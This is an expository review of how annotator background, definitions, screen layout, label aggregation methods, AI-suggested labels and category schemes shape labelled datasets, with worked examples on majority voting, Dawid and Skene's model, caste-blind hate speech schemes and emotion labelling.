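Someone who has to guess each annotator's answer without knowing their country does best by always guessing "offensive", which is right 55% of the time. If they know the country, "offensive" is still the best guess for annotators from the first country, where it is right 60% of the time. For annotators from the second, either guess is right half the time. Knowing the country therefore doesn't improve the overall success rate, which is still 55%.

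A requester's choice of where to hire can change a dataset noticeably, even though nationality is a weak predictor of how any one annotator will label. If three annotators judge the post and the majority decides, the post is labelled "offensive" about 65% of the time with annotators from the first country and 50% with annotators from the second.

The "ecological fallacy" is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing an annotator's demographic group helps predict their labels. They used 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators in the United States who had judged whether comments were toxic. They trained a model on each annotator's labels and had it predict the same person's labels for new comments. They then added information about gender, age, education or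 sexual orientation, one at a time. None of these improved the predictions significantly. For women, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without information on gender and 62.25 with it. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, it scored 62.41.

This test made it hard for demographic information to improve predictions, because the model already had examples of each person's labels. If women did judge some comments differently, their labels would already reflect this. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tested predictions for people who were not in the training data. It used 147,297 labels from five tasks, including rating politeness and offensiveness, and a fairly small language model, Llama 3 8B. For annotators in the training data, age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, and a personal identification number improved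 them much more. For new annotators, the four characteristics barely improved on predictions made from the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the small gain among familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, such as the only Asian man in his late thirties with a graduate degree. The model could use such a description to identify the individual, without learning anything about Asian men or graduates.

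These are good reasons to doubt that a requester can represent "the Asian view" by hiring a few Asian annotators. They are compatible with Sap and colleagues' findings, because Orlikowski and colleagues tested broad characteristics on general material, while the strongest results in *Annotators with Attitudes* concerned racial attitudes and posts about race. All the annotators in both of Orlikowski's studies lived in the United States, so the results cannot show how much nationality matters.

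In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, a review of research on disagreement, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view. They report that annotators' race helps predict their hate speech labels, but gender and education do not, while their social media use and whether they consider toxic content online a problem help considerably. The evidence on race comes from earlier work by Fleisig, in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings and annotators' identification numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues, who found the reverse, acknowledge the conflict and suggest that the datasets or the design of the models may explain it, but nobody has yet shown which.

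Fleisig and colleagues also argue that there are reasons to recruit widely besides how well annotators' backgrounds predict their labels. People with different backgrounds deserve to be heard even if they usually agree, and a group may differ from others on only a few items, which a test over thousands of mixed comments could easily miss. If people from one region recognise an insult that others miss in 30 posts out of 20,000, their origin will barely help predict their labels overall, but annotators from that region will be essential for labelling those 30 posts.

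### One name, three definitions

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) varied the definitions of bias given to participants while keeping the news articles and the screen the same. They recruited 354 people in the United States, roughly matching the population in politics, gender and age. Each participant read six articles from a pool of 300 and rated every article for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind, the researchers wrote three definitions based on different research traditions, each in a short and a long version. Participants saw only one version of one definition, assigned at random, so differences between the groups' average ratings very likely come from the definitions.

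In the results table, "share of variation" is the share of the variation in ratings explained by the choice among the three definitions. The last column gives the agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) among people who rated the same article with the same definition.

| Kind of bias | What the three definitions covered | Largest gap in average rating | Share of variation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
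| Linguistic | Loaded words; grammar that hides who acted; demeaning labels | 0.8 | 4.4% | 0.17 |
| Gender | Who gets quoted; stereotypes; irrelevant personal details | 0.3 | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| Political | Praise and blame; choice of issues; interpretation of events | 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.56 |
| Context | Missing facts; unequal treatment of sources; emotional details | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.18 |

The choice of definition had a statistically significant effect for all four kinds of bias. The effect was by far the largest for linguistic bias, where people who looked for loaded words gave an average rating of 3.77, compared with 2.97 for people who looked for demeaning labels. For linguistic, gender and political bias, definitions mattered most for articles with middling ratings, where a requester most needs guidance.

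The long versions added an explanation and two more examples, but they raised ratings only for linguistic bias, by about a quarter of a point. Wessel and colleagues deliberately wrote them to describe the same idea at greater length, without rules for borderline cases, so this result need not conflict with that of Röttger and colleagues, whose detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. A longer definition probably helps annotators only when it answers a question that the short one left open.

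Wessel and colleagues predicted before the experiment that annotators' political orientation and attitudes to gender would matter less than the definition, and their results supported this. After they accounted for the definition, each characteristic had an effect of at most 0.1 points, compared with gaps of 0.2 to 0.8 points between definitions.

Annotators' politics may still have affected their labels. The articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, so if liberals saw bias in conservative outlets and conservatives saw it in liberal ones, the two tendencies would mostly cancel out in an average over all the articles. Wessel and colleagues do not report whether people judged the other side's outlets more harshly. The alpha of 0.56 for political bias is some evidence against a strong tendency of this kind, because people who saw bias only in their opponents' articles would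 be unlikely to agree that much.

The limit of 0.1 points may apply to each step on the political scale, since statistical models of this type usually express an effect per step. The scale had eight positions, from very liberal to very conservative. If so, people at opposite ends could differ by as much as 0.7 points. The real difference may be close to zero, but this maximum is larger than the gap between definitions for three of the four kinds of bias.

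The size of the definition effect also depends on which definitions are compared. Wessel and colleagues chose definitions that were as different as they could defend. News articles probably contain loaded words more often than demeaning labels, so ratings should differ if everyone applies the definitions correctly. This matters because all three definitions of linguistic bias come from existing research. Someone who merged datasets because each had a "linguistic bias" column would be combining answers to different questions.

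Even for linguistic bias, the definition explained only 4.4% of the variation, little more than the 3.6% that country and region together explained in the ratings of offensiveness. The two figures come from different tasks and statistical models, so comparing them does not establish which factor is stronger. But in both projects, most of the variation came from other sources, including the items and the individual annotators. Wessel and colleagues could not measure how much came from lasting differences between individuals, because nobody rated the same article twice.

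Wessel and colleagues also gave the definitions to four AI models, whose ratings usually shifted more than people's did. For gender bias, the largest gap in ratings between definitions was 0.80 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.34 for the human annotators. A small Llama model was an exception, with a gap of 0.06, because it found hardly any gender bias under any definition. The researchers suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to whichever definition they receive, while models follow the wording more literally. If so, annotators still rely partly on their own understanding when a requester gives them a definition. It is also possible that some participants did not read the definitions closely.

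### The layout of the screen

Labels can also change when the annotators and the definitions stay the same. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone saw the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person one of five screen layouts.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
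|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators labelled a quarter more tweets as hate speech when they went through the whole set answering only that question than when one screen asked them whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it was offensive. Survey researchers know that people settle for an answer that seems good enough, and someone who has ticked "offensive" may feel that they have already labelled the tweet adequately. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks.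 A requester who chooses it to save money will also get fewer hate speech labels, even if they have no opinion on what hate speech is.

Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from different layouts, and found an alpha between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the layout, because only three people labelled each tweet in each layout, and they were different people each time. The majorities would have differed somewhat even with the same layout, and comparing two groups that used the same one would have shown by how much. When the researchers trained a model on the labels from each layout, the models' predictions agreed more closely, at 0.75 to 0.84. The models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. The layout may therefore have changed how readily people chose a label more than it changed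 their idea of hate speech.

Labels also depend on what annotators think the task is for. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description, perhaps because they thought of the person who might get into trouble. Similarly, an annotator who suspects that the label "hateful" will lead to a ban may hesitate to apply it, even if it would seem obvious in an opinion survey.

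In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) changed the task to bring out more of the annotators' own experience. They had 104 people in the United States and Canada each rate ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. Before labelling, 60 of them had a short conversation with an AI system about their connection to the subject. The system wrote up their answers as a brief personal account, which they could consult while they worked. The other 44 labelled the posts without this conversation.

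Participants who had the conversation gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others. They also agreed less with one another (an alpha of 0.07 compared with 0.11), so they did not simply move towards a common answer. The researchers had recruited half the participants for their direct experience of the subject, such as being a migrant. These participants found the posts more relevant to them, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

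Munir and colleagues conclude that a person's background can go unused until the task prompts them to draw on it. If they are right, studies that compare demographic groups on an ordinary labelling screen will underestimate what those groups could contribute. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers wrote the posts so that experience would affect how people read them. Participants who had just discussed anti-migrant feeling may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm. The lower agreement makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because only some of them may have guessed.

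### Differences that fixed categories hide

A more basic limitation of all the comparisons between annotators is that Sap, Lee, Davani and their colleagues chose the categories, so annotators could differ only in how they applied them. An annotator who thought that whether a post was offensive was the wrong question could still only rate its offensiveness.

In Sap and colleagues' study, traditionally minded Americans rated swearing as more offensive than others did, and prejudice against Black people as less offensive. "Offensive" therefore covered at least two ideas, bad manners and contempt for a group, and annotators gave them different weight. If a post contained both, one annotator might rate it 4 because of the swearing and another might rate it 4 because of the prejudice. They would agree on the rating while objecting to different things, and might have put the post in different categories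 if they had written the categories themselves. Sap and colleagues could detect the difference only because they had sorted the posts by type beforehand. If annotators in Ghana or Vietnam made a distinction that no researcher had thought of, their ratings in D3CODE would not reveal it.

Two people who agree on what is offensive may still give different ratings, because one uses the top of the scale freely and the other saves it for extreme cases. The higher averages in Arab countries could partly reflect how annotators there use the scale, rather than what they find offensive.

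Demographic effects, weak or strong, are therefore poor evidence of whether requesters' categories suit everyone or people in other countries have different ones. To find out, researchers have to let people name the categories themselves, as some have done with emotions. The media bias experiment offered twelve definitions but did not let participants name their own categories. A participant who thought an article was unfair to poor people had no category for that, and could at best record it as a problem of language, politics or context.

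## What happens to dissent when labels are combined or machines do the labelling

An annotator's dissenting judgement can be missing from the finished dataset because requesters usually combine several people's labels into one. Some requesters now also have a machine suggest the labels, or assign them without any annotator.

### Majority voting

Suppose a post contains a coded insult that only a fifth of the annotators in a pool recognise. Each of them calls the post hateful with probability 0.9, and each of the others does so with probability 0.3. An annotator drawn at random therefore says "hateful" with probability

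0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

If the requester draws five annotators and goes by the majority, the post counts as hateful when at least three of them say so. The probability of that is

10 × 0.42³ × 0.58² + 5 × 0.42⁴ × 0.58 + 0.42⁵ ≈ 0.35.

| Who votes | Chance that the final label is "hateful" |
|---|---|
| One annotator from the whole pool | 42% |
| Five from the whole pool | 35% |
| 101 from the whole pool | 5% |
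| 1,001 from the whole pool | almost 0 |
| Five who recognise the insult | 99% |
| Five who do not | 16% |

Requesters often hire more annotators per item to make labels more reliable. Here, a larger panel makes the label more predictable only by removing what was left of the minority's reading.

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But if each is more likely to be wrong, the majority of a larger group is more certain to be wrong. If the post is hateful, the average annotator in this pool is right only 42% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 will almost certainly get it wrong. The requester cannot use the theorem to work out which case applies, because that depends on whether the post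 is hateful.

### Dawid and Skene's model

Majority voting also gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way round this. They were working with patient records, which can contain errors even though nobody has the true answers to check them against. Their method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together:

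1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gave each label to items of each kind. Also count how common each true label is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how probable each true label is for every item. Labels from annotators with low error rates now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

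The formula for step 3 is

P(true label is *k*) ∝ π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*) × θ₂(*k*) × … × θₘ(*k*),

where π(*k*) is how common label *k* is, and each θ(*k*) is the estimated probability that the annotator in question would give the label they gave if *k* were true. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for annotators who make different kinds of error, where it does better than a majority vote. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a "workhorse" for crowdsourcing, though also a simplified version of reality.

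The simplification can be costly for a minority. Suppose five annotators label 300 posts, of which 100 are openly hateful, 100 are harmless and 100 contain coded insults. All five label the openly hateful and harmless posts correctly 90% of the time. One of them, Ana, recognises the coded insults and calls those posts hateful 90% of the time, while the other four do so 30% of the time. If the first guess is the majority label, step 2 gives these results on average:

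| | Ana | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Says "hateful" when the guess is "hateful" | 92% | 82% |
| Says "hateful" when the guess is "not hateful" | 41% | 13% |
| Estimated accuracy | 74% | 85% |
| Real accuracy if coded insults are hateful | 90% | 70% |
| Real accuracy if they are not | 63% | 83% |

The method rates Ana as the worst of the five annotators. In step 3, her "hateful" label roughly doubles the odds that a post is hateful, while the same label from anyone else multiplies them by about six. The low rating is fair if coded insults are not hateful, but if they are, she is the best annotator by a wide margin, and the method discounts her because she noticed something the others missed. The five annotators' labels are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can show whether coded insults are hateful.

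*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the assumptions responsible for this: annotators' behaviour does not change, their errors are independent of one another, and an annotator's answer depends on the item only through its true label. The last assumption rules out an annotator who is ordinary on most posts and unusually perceptive on one kind.

A later model, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each item is. It gives the probability of a correct label as 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.1. GLAD could therefore class the coded insults as difficult and penalise Ana less for them. It still treats each post as having one true label, and its only evidence about that label is the same five opinions.

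### How much disagreement is noise?

*The Consensus Trap* calls this way of thinking the "noisy sensor" fallacy. It argues that statisticians treat annotators as faulty instruments and remove disagreements that may reflect real differences in experience. It describes majority voting as one of the main places where demographic discrimination occurs, because the largest group's reading replaces everyone else's.

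The review began with 30,897 records from seven research conferences between 2020 and 2025. An automated keyword search reduced these to 3,043, screening titles and abstracts left 489, and reading the full papers left 346. A paper needed votes from two of three reviewers to pass screening, so the team also used majority voting, although it discussed disagreements. Three researchers then grouped the papers by theme.

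This is a reasonable way to map a debate, but it cannot measure how often requesters discard dissent. A paper could be admitted for keywords such as "epistemic justice" or "positionality", which critics of aggregation use far more than engineers do. Papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had to pass a stricter filter, and the conference contributed 18 papers out of 16,453. Companies that never publish their methods are missing.

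Defenders of aggregation can reply that a lot of disagreement is noise, because people misread posts, click the wrong button and get tired. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community discussions. The researchers mixed in questions on which 13 or 14 out of 15 people had agreed in an earlier trial, and annotators failed 11.6% of them. Some of those failures may have been deliberate dissent, but given the strong earlier agreement, most were probably slips.

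Aggregation corrects most accidental mislabelling. If five annotators each mislabel a clear post 11.6% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 1.3% of the time. A requester who kept every label as a valid perspective would keep many mistakes. A content moderation system must also either remove a post or leave it up, so someone eventually has to turn the disagreement into a decision.

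The defence is strongest for questions with a definite answer and for prescriptive labelling, and much weaker when the requester asked for annotators' opinions. Even in prescriptive labelling, it justifies correcting random slips but not assuming that all dissent is random. Ana's departures from the majority don't look like careless mistakes, because they occur on one recognisable kind of post.

### Keeping the disagreement

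A requester can keep the distribution of annotators' answers instead of a single label. If 42% of annotators call a post hateful, the requester trains the model to predict that share. *The Consensus Trap* reports that researchers have adapted several statistical methods for this purpose, including a "soft" version of Dawid and Skene's.

A distribution shows that people disagreed but not why. If nobody in the pool recognised the insult and everyone was unsure, each annotator might say "hateful" with probability 0.42. The distribution would be the same as in the pool where a fifth of the annotators are nearly certain. With only five labels per post, it would also be crude, since the recorded share of "hateful" labels could only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

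To tell these pools apart, the requester has to record who gave each label. In a pool where everyone is equally unsure, an annotator who calls one coded insult hateful still has a 42% chance of calling the next one hateful. In the divided pool the chance rises to 56%, because the first label makes it more likely that the annotator is one of those who recognise such insults. An annotator who gives three "hateful" labels in a row has an 87% chance of belonging to this group.

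Annotator-level models use this kind of pattern to predict how each person would label a new item, learning from the text and from that person's earlier labels. Orlikowski and colleagues improved predictions by including annotators' identification numbers, a gain that Fleisig's earlier work did not find. Their result suggests that some disagreement comes from stable differences between people, since random slips would be impossible to predict.

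But an annotator can differ consistently from others without having thought about the labels. Someone who always clicks "not hateful" to finish sooner is consistent, and an annotator-level model will learn that habit just as accurately as it learns Ana's reading of coded insults. A requester can tell the two apart by checking whether the unusual labels cluster on particular kinds of post, having people label some items again after a few weeks, or asking them for their reasons.

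When individual judgements are kept, someone still has to decide which of them should count. Jury Learning, a system by Gordon and colleagues that *The Consensus Trap* discusses at length, lets a developer choose the make-up of an imaginary jury and predicts how its members would label a comment. Changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about toxicity, which on a large social network would affect an enormous number of posts. Choosing a jury is as much an exercise of power as choosing a definition. Its advantage over a majority vote is that the developer has to make the choice openly, so others can argue with it.

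### Checking a machine's labels

Annotators may also have fewer chances to disagree. *The Consensus Trap* argues that their work is shifting from producing labels to checking a machine's, and that they are "significantly more likely to confirm a plausible machine suggestion" than to do the work that disagreement requires. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees.

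In some projects, annotators have moved from labelling data to checking a model's labels. Annotators for Meta's SAM 3, for example, accepted or rejected outlines that a model had drawn. But the review lists only 26 of its 346 papers under this theme and gives no figure for how many requesters work this way, so it does not show that most annotators have made this change.

The review cites six studies for anchoring, one of which supports the claim only in part. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians mark the medical terms in doctors' notes and match each term to one of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second stage, software had already filled in some answers for most participants. When the software had marked the right words but attached the wrong concept, these participants were more likely to correct the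 mistake than to accept it, and the median participant accepted it only 17% of the time.

Participants accepted some of the software's wrong suggestions, especially plausible ones. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the medical vocabulary defined as mental perseverance, and ten participants accepted it.

The suggestions had a larger effect on the terms the software had left out. Participants with suggestions marked 58% of these, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions, so that comparison is weak by itself, but Levy and colleagues also compared people with their own earlier performance. On average, those who received suggestions found 12% fewer of these terms than before, while the others found 4% more. The participants did not notice this, and all of them said the suggestions had made it easier to find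 the remaining terms.

This matters for dissent because annotators often understand something that the scheme or the machine has left out. The clinicians were good at rejecting a bad answer they were shown, but worse at adding an answer that nobody had offered.

By contrast, the main result of another of the six studies is that AI suggestions can improve labels when the question has a definite answer. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, asked 78 professional annotators to find every face in a set of videos so that software could blur them. One group worked with a "zealous" AI that suggested even doubtful faces, and these annotators finished sooner and missed fewer faces than those without AI. Another group worked with a "restrained" AI that suggested only faces it detected with high confidence.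 These annotators did worse after the researchers took the AI away, so a badly chosen assistant may harm people's skills.

The best evidence of anchoring on matters of interpretation comes from an experiment that the review does not cite. Schroeder and colleagues recruited 410 annotators, most of whom labelled excerpts from discussions about Covid vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested.

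| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's themes that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when the majority's labels count as correct (1 = perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Someone who used the assisted labels to study why New Yorkers got vaccinated would conclude that data mattered to many of them, whereas the unassisted labels suggest that it hardly mattered.

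The experiment doesn't show which set of labels is better. Twenty themes are hard to keep in mind, and the suggestions may have reminded people of themes they would otherwise have missed. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might make suggestions closer to what people would have chosen alone. But the last column of scores would be misleading with any model, because it measures GPT-4 against labels that GPT-4 helped to produce. A requester who saw only the 0.79 would mistake it for independent human approval.

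### Language models as annotators

When a language model does all the labelling, the category scheme becomes a prompt, which the model can apply to as many items as the budget allows. Unlike a human annotator, the model has no wages to lose by disagreeing and no personal experience of being insulted. In some ways this is the purest form of prescriptive labelling. In the experiment on definitions of media bias, most of the AI models followed a change of wording more closely than people did, so a prompt probably gives the requester more control than a manual for annotators does.

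That control is limited to cases the definition covers. In other cases, human annotators rely on their experience and models rely on patterns from their training. Several researchers have therefore asked whose judgements the models' labels resemble.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) had 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. It compared their ratings with those each demographic group of annotators had given the same texts. When the prompt did not describe a person to imitate, the models' ratings tended to be closest to those of white, college-educated annotators.

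For each model, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) took the quarter of human annotators whose labels were closest to the model's and calculated what share of each of ten demographic groups fell into that quarter. The models, from Meta and Alibaba, were small, with one to eight billion parameters. The study reports that they matched some groups better than others across models and tasks, and suggests that this is due to the tasks or to similarities in the models' training texts. On one dataset, however, the closest groups changed from model to model, which does not fit the idea of a single built-in point of view.

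*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that, across four tasks and three models, how much people disagreed with one another about a text was the strongest predictor of how often a model agreed with annotators. Annotators' demographics had less influence. The study concludes that social scientists can use language models for labelling without substantially harming the representation of different groups.

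Part of that result is arithmetic. If annotators split 58 to 42 over a post, a model that gives one label can agree with at most 58% of them, however fair it is, whereas it can match all of them when they agree. Disagreement among people would therefore predict disagreement with the model even if the model always sided with the same group. The finding is still useful, because it fits the evidence that demographic groups differ only modestly in most of their labels. A model can lean slightly towards one group on average and do most of its harm on the few texts where that group misses something.

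One remedy with mixed results is to tell the model whom to imitate, for instance a Black woman in her sixties without a degree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that such profiles help with some groups and hurt with others, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) describes cases in which adding characteristics lowers agreement with people. This would make sense if demographic characteristics only weakly predict how an individual labels. The model has to infer everything else about the person, and may rely on a stereotype to do so.

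Using several models does not necessarily add several points of view either. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had two language models classify comments in computer code and combined their labels with Dawid and Skene's method, starting from 400 human labels. The method assumes that the two models make independent errors. Schroeder and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption for subjective tasks. GPT-4's themes matched those of Meta's Llama with a score of 0.62, but matched the unassisted annotators' themes with a score of only 0.47. Llama's score against the annotators was 0.44. If both models make the same error, the method will treat their agreement as strong evidence, and a person who disagrees with both will look unreliable. Starting from human labels reduces this danger, provided those labels include the kinds of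 items the models get wrong.

### When all the answers are alike

In preference data for chatbots, annotators usually choose between a model's answers instead of assigning named categories. They can choose only from the answers shown, so those answers limit what annotators can express, as a category scheme would.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that the candidate answers are often so similar that they hide differences between the people choosing among them, and that the usual way of collecting preferences cannot teach a model certain preferences. Neither adding annotators nor modelling them individually would solve this problem.

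Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad when their parents want them to stay. Of 100 annotators, 60 would favour an answer that puts the user's ambitions first, and 40 would favour one that gives more weight to the parents. But all four of the model's answers advise the user to follow their ambitions, so all the annotators pick whichever is clearest or kindest. In the data, all 100 people chose an answer that puts ambition first, and the only disagreement left is about style. Even a developer who kept every individual choice, with the annotator's name, would find no sign of the 40 people's view.

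Majority voting starts from labels that include the minority's views, but here the dissent disappears before labelling begins, and annotators may not realise that they had a different preference. The cause need not be a requester's opinion about families, since a model that has learned one typical way of answering will produce four versions of it without being told to.

Zhang and colleagues propose showing annotators answers that differ in substance. They built a dataset called Community Alignment this way, so that annotators' choices can reveal their values as well as the wording they prefer. They do not argue that a chatbot should satisfy every preference the data reveal. A developer may have good reasons to reject some preferences, but can only weigh those that the data contain.

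## Whether the labels are valid across cultures

A requester can keep every annotator's answer and still end up with labels that measure the wrong thing. Psychologists and survey researchers call a measure valid if it measures what they intend it to, and their tests for validity also work for labels. A label is culturally valid to the degree that it measures the intended thing among the people the requester applies it to.

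### Three tests

A labelling scheme has content validity if its categories together cover everything the requester wants to measure and nothing else. A hate speech scheme whose categories leave out attacks on disabled people lacks content validity, however carefully annotators apply it.

A label has construct validity if it measures the thing it names rather than something that tends to accompany it. If annotators choose "hateful" mainly when a post contains swearing, the label measures rudeness and will miss hateful posts that are politely worded. Researchers test validity by comparing the labels with other evidence. For emotion labels, they might ask the writer of a message what he or she felt.

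Measurement invariance is about comparing groups. Let T be the true state of an item, L its label and G the group it comes from. The labels are invariant if

P(L = *l* | T = *t*, G = *g*) = P(L = *l* | T = *t*) for every group *g*.

If the labels are invariant, two equally hateful posts, one in Hindi and one in English, have the same chance of being labelled "hateful", but the share of posts with that label can differ between the languages. Suppose 20% of posts in one language are hateful and 10% in the other, and annotators in both give the label to 90% of hateful posts and 5% of harmless ones. The labels are then invariant, although annotators label 22% of posts hateful in the first language and 13.5% in the second. If they also labelled 22% hateful in the second language, while still identifying 90% of the hateful posts, they would be mislabelling about 14% of harmless posts, nearly three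 times the rate in the first language.

A requester can apply these three tests only after deciding what the labels are for. The audit of Twitter against its own policy, for example, needed labels that covered the policy but did not need labels for hate that the policy leaves out.

High agreement between annotators establishes none of the three. Krippendorff's alpha compares labels only with other labels, not with the true state of the item. Annotators who follow the same scheme share its omissions, and annotators in two countries can agree closely within each country while reading the same post in opposite ways. Very low agreement is more informative, because a single label can hardly track anything closely if the people assigning it differ almost at random.

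*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety dataset for ten African languages. An AI model wrote scenarios for each country, and local annotators checked whether they were plausible. For Wolof, spoken in Senegal, annotators rated only about 85% of scenarios plausible, compared with nearly 99% or more for every other language. Yet the Wolof annotators agreed perfectly on the labels for the prompts built on those scenarios. Agreement across the ten languages, measured by alpha, averaged 0.98, partly because the team told annotators when agreement in their language was low and asked them to review their work. The review may have corrected mistakes, or it may have led annotators to choose the answer they thought the others would give.

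### A scheme without caste

Suppose a social network in India has 10,000 posts and 1,000 are hateful, 300 of them only because they attack people by caste. The labelling scheme lists race, religion, sex and disability but not caste, like the definition based on US law that annotators in Venezuela had to apply. Careful annotators label 700 posts hateful and 9,300 not hateful, including those 300, and a model learns to reproduce every label.

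| | Measured against the labels | Measured against all the hate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 97% |
| Hateful posts found | 700 of 700 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Caste attacks found | None to find | 0 of 300 |

The model finds 70% of the hate, the most that a model faithful to these labels can find. A more realistic model that caught 90% of the posts labelled as hate would find 63%. Even the true accuracy of 97% looks reassuring, because most posts are harmless.

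Hiring more annotators, raising the pass mark or combining the labels better would change nothing here, because the labelling scheme would stay the same. To discover the gap, the requester needs evidence from outside the scheme. It could, for instance, collect posts reported as abusive by organisations of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and count how many the model detects.

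The labels are not invariant either, since a hateful post about religion always gets the hate label and a hateful post about caste never does. This would distort comparisons between countries. If caste attacks made up 30% of the hate in one country and 1% in another, the model would score 100% against the labels in both but detect only 70% of the hate in the first and 99% in the second.

### Emotions with and without a list

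Most emotion datasets use some version of six categories that the psychologist Paul Ekman considered universal: joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. Much of the evidence for universality comes from forced-choice studies, in which people see a face and pick a word from a list. The list supplies the concepts, so someone who would have described a face as "staring at something" still has to choose "fear" or "surprise", and the researcher counts the answer as recognition of an emotion.

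In 2014 the psychologist Maria Gendron and her colleagues tried to avoid this. They asked Americans and Himba people, herders in northern Namibia, to sort photographs of posed faces into piles by emotion, at first without giving them emotion words. The Americans produced roughly the expected piles and the Himba did not. When emotion words were provided, both groups came closer to the expected pattern, though large differences remained. The words had therefore produced part of the apparent universality, even among Americans.

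Defenders of universal emotions, including Ekman and Disa Sauter, replied in 2015 to a companion study that used vocal sounds. In an earlier experiment by Sauter, Himba listeners heard a short story about an emotion and chose which of two sounds fitted it. Gendron's team suspected that the listeners had only told pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones. Sauter and her colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that listeners did better than chance even when both sounds were pleasant or both were unpleasant.

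Both results can be right, because people may recognise a distinction when somebody offers it but not use it when they sort things themselves. Forced choice can show that annotators are able to use the list, but not that they would have divided feelings that way on their own. A dataset labelled by forced choice is therefore weak evidence of how people in Namibia understand emotion.

### Indian readers of Reddit

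In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) labelled 58,009 English Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral", compared with Ekman's six emotions. To draw up the list, they consulted research on emotion in video and speech, labelled a sample themselves and let annotators in a pilot suggest further emotions. Joy is the only good feeling on Ekman's list, while theirs also includes gratitude, pride, relief and several others.

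All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India. Reddit is an American site with more users in the United States than in any other country, although Demszky and colleagues do not report where the writers lived. The annotators had to identify the emotion the writer expressed without knowing who wrote the comment or which forum it came from. An annotator who did not know that Americans can use "bless your heart" as an insult would probably label it "caring".

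The team had reason to expect little trouble. Earlier research, in which one of them took part, had found that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions in tone of voice along largely the same dimensions. That finding supports using one list for both countries, but it doesn't show that people in one will catch the other's irony and slang.

At least two annotators chose the same label for 94% of the comments, and a statistical analysis found that they distinguished all 27 emotions consistently. Since the annotators all came from one country, this is evidence of reliability within that group. A model trained first on these labels did better on other emotion datasets when it had only 100 or 200 examples to learn from, which is better evidence of construct validity. One of those datasets, ISEAR, contains personal reports from 3,000 people of different cultural backgrounds. The labels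 must therefore capture something about emotion beyond the 82 annotators' habits, though the advantage disappeared when the model had plenty of examples.

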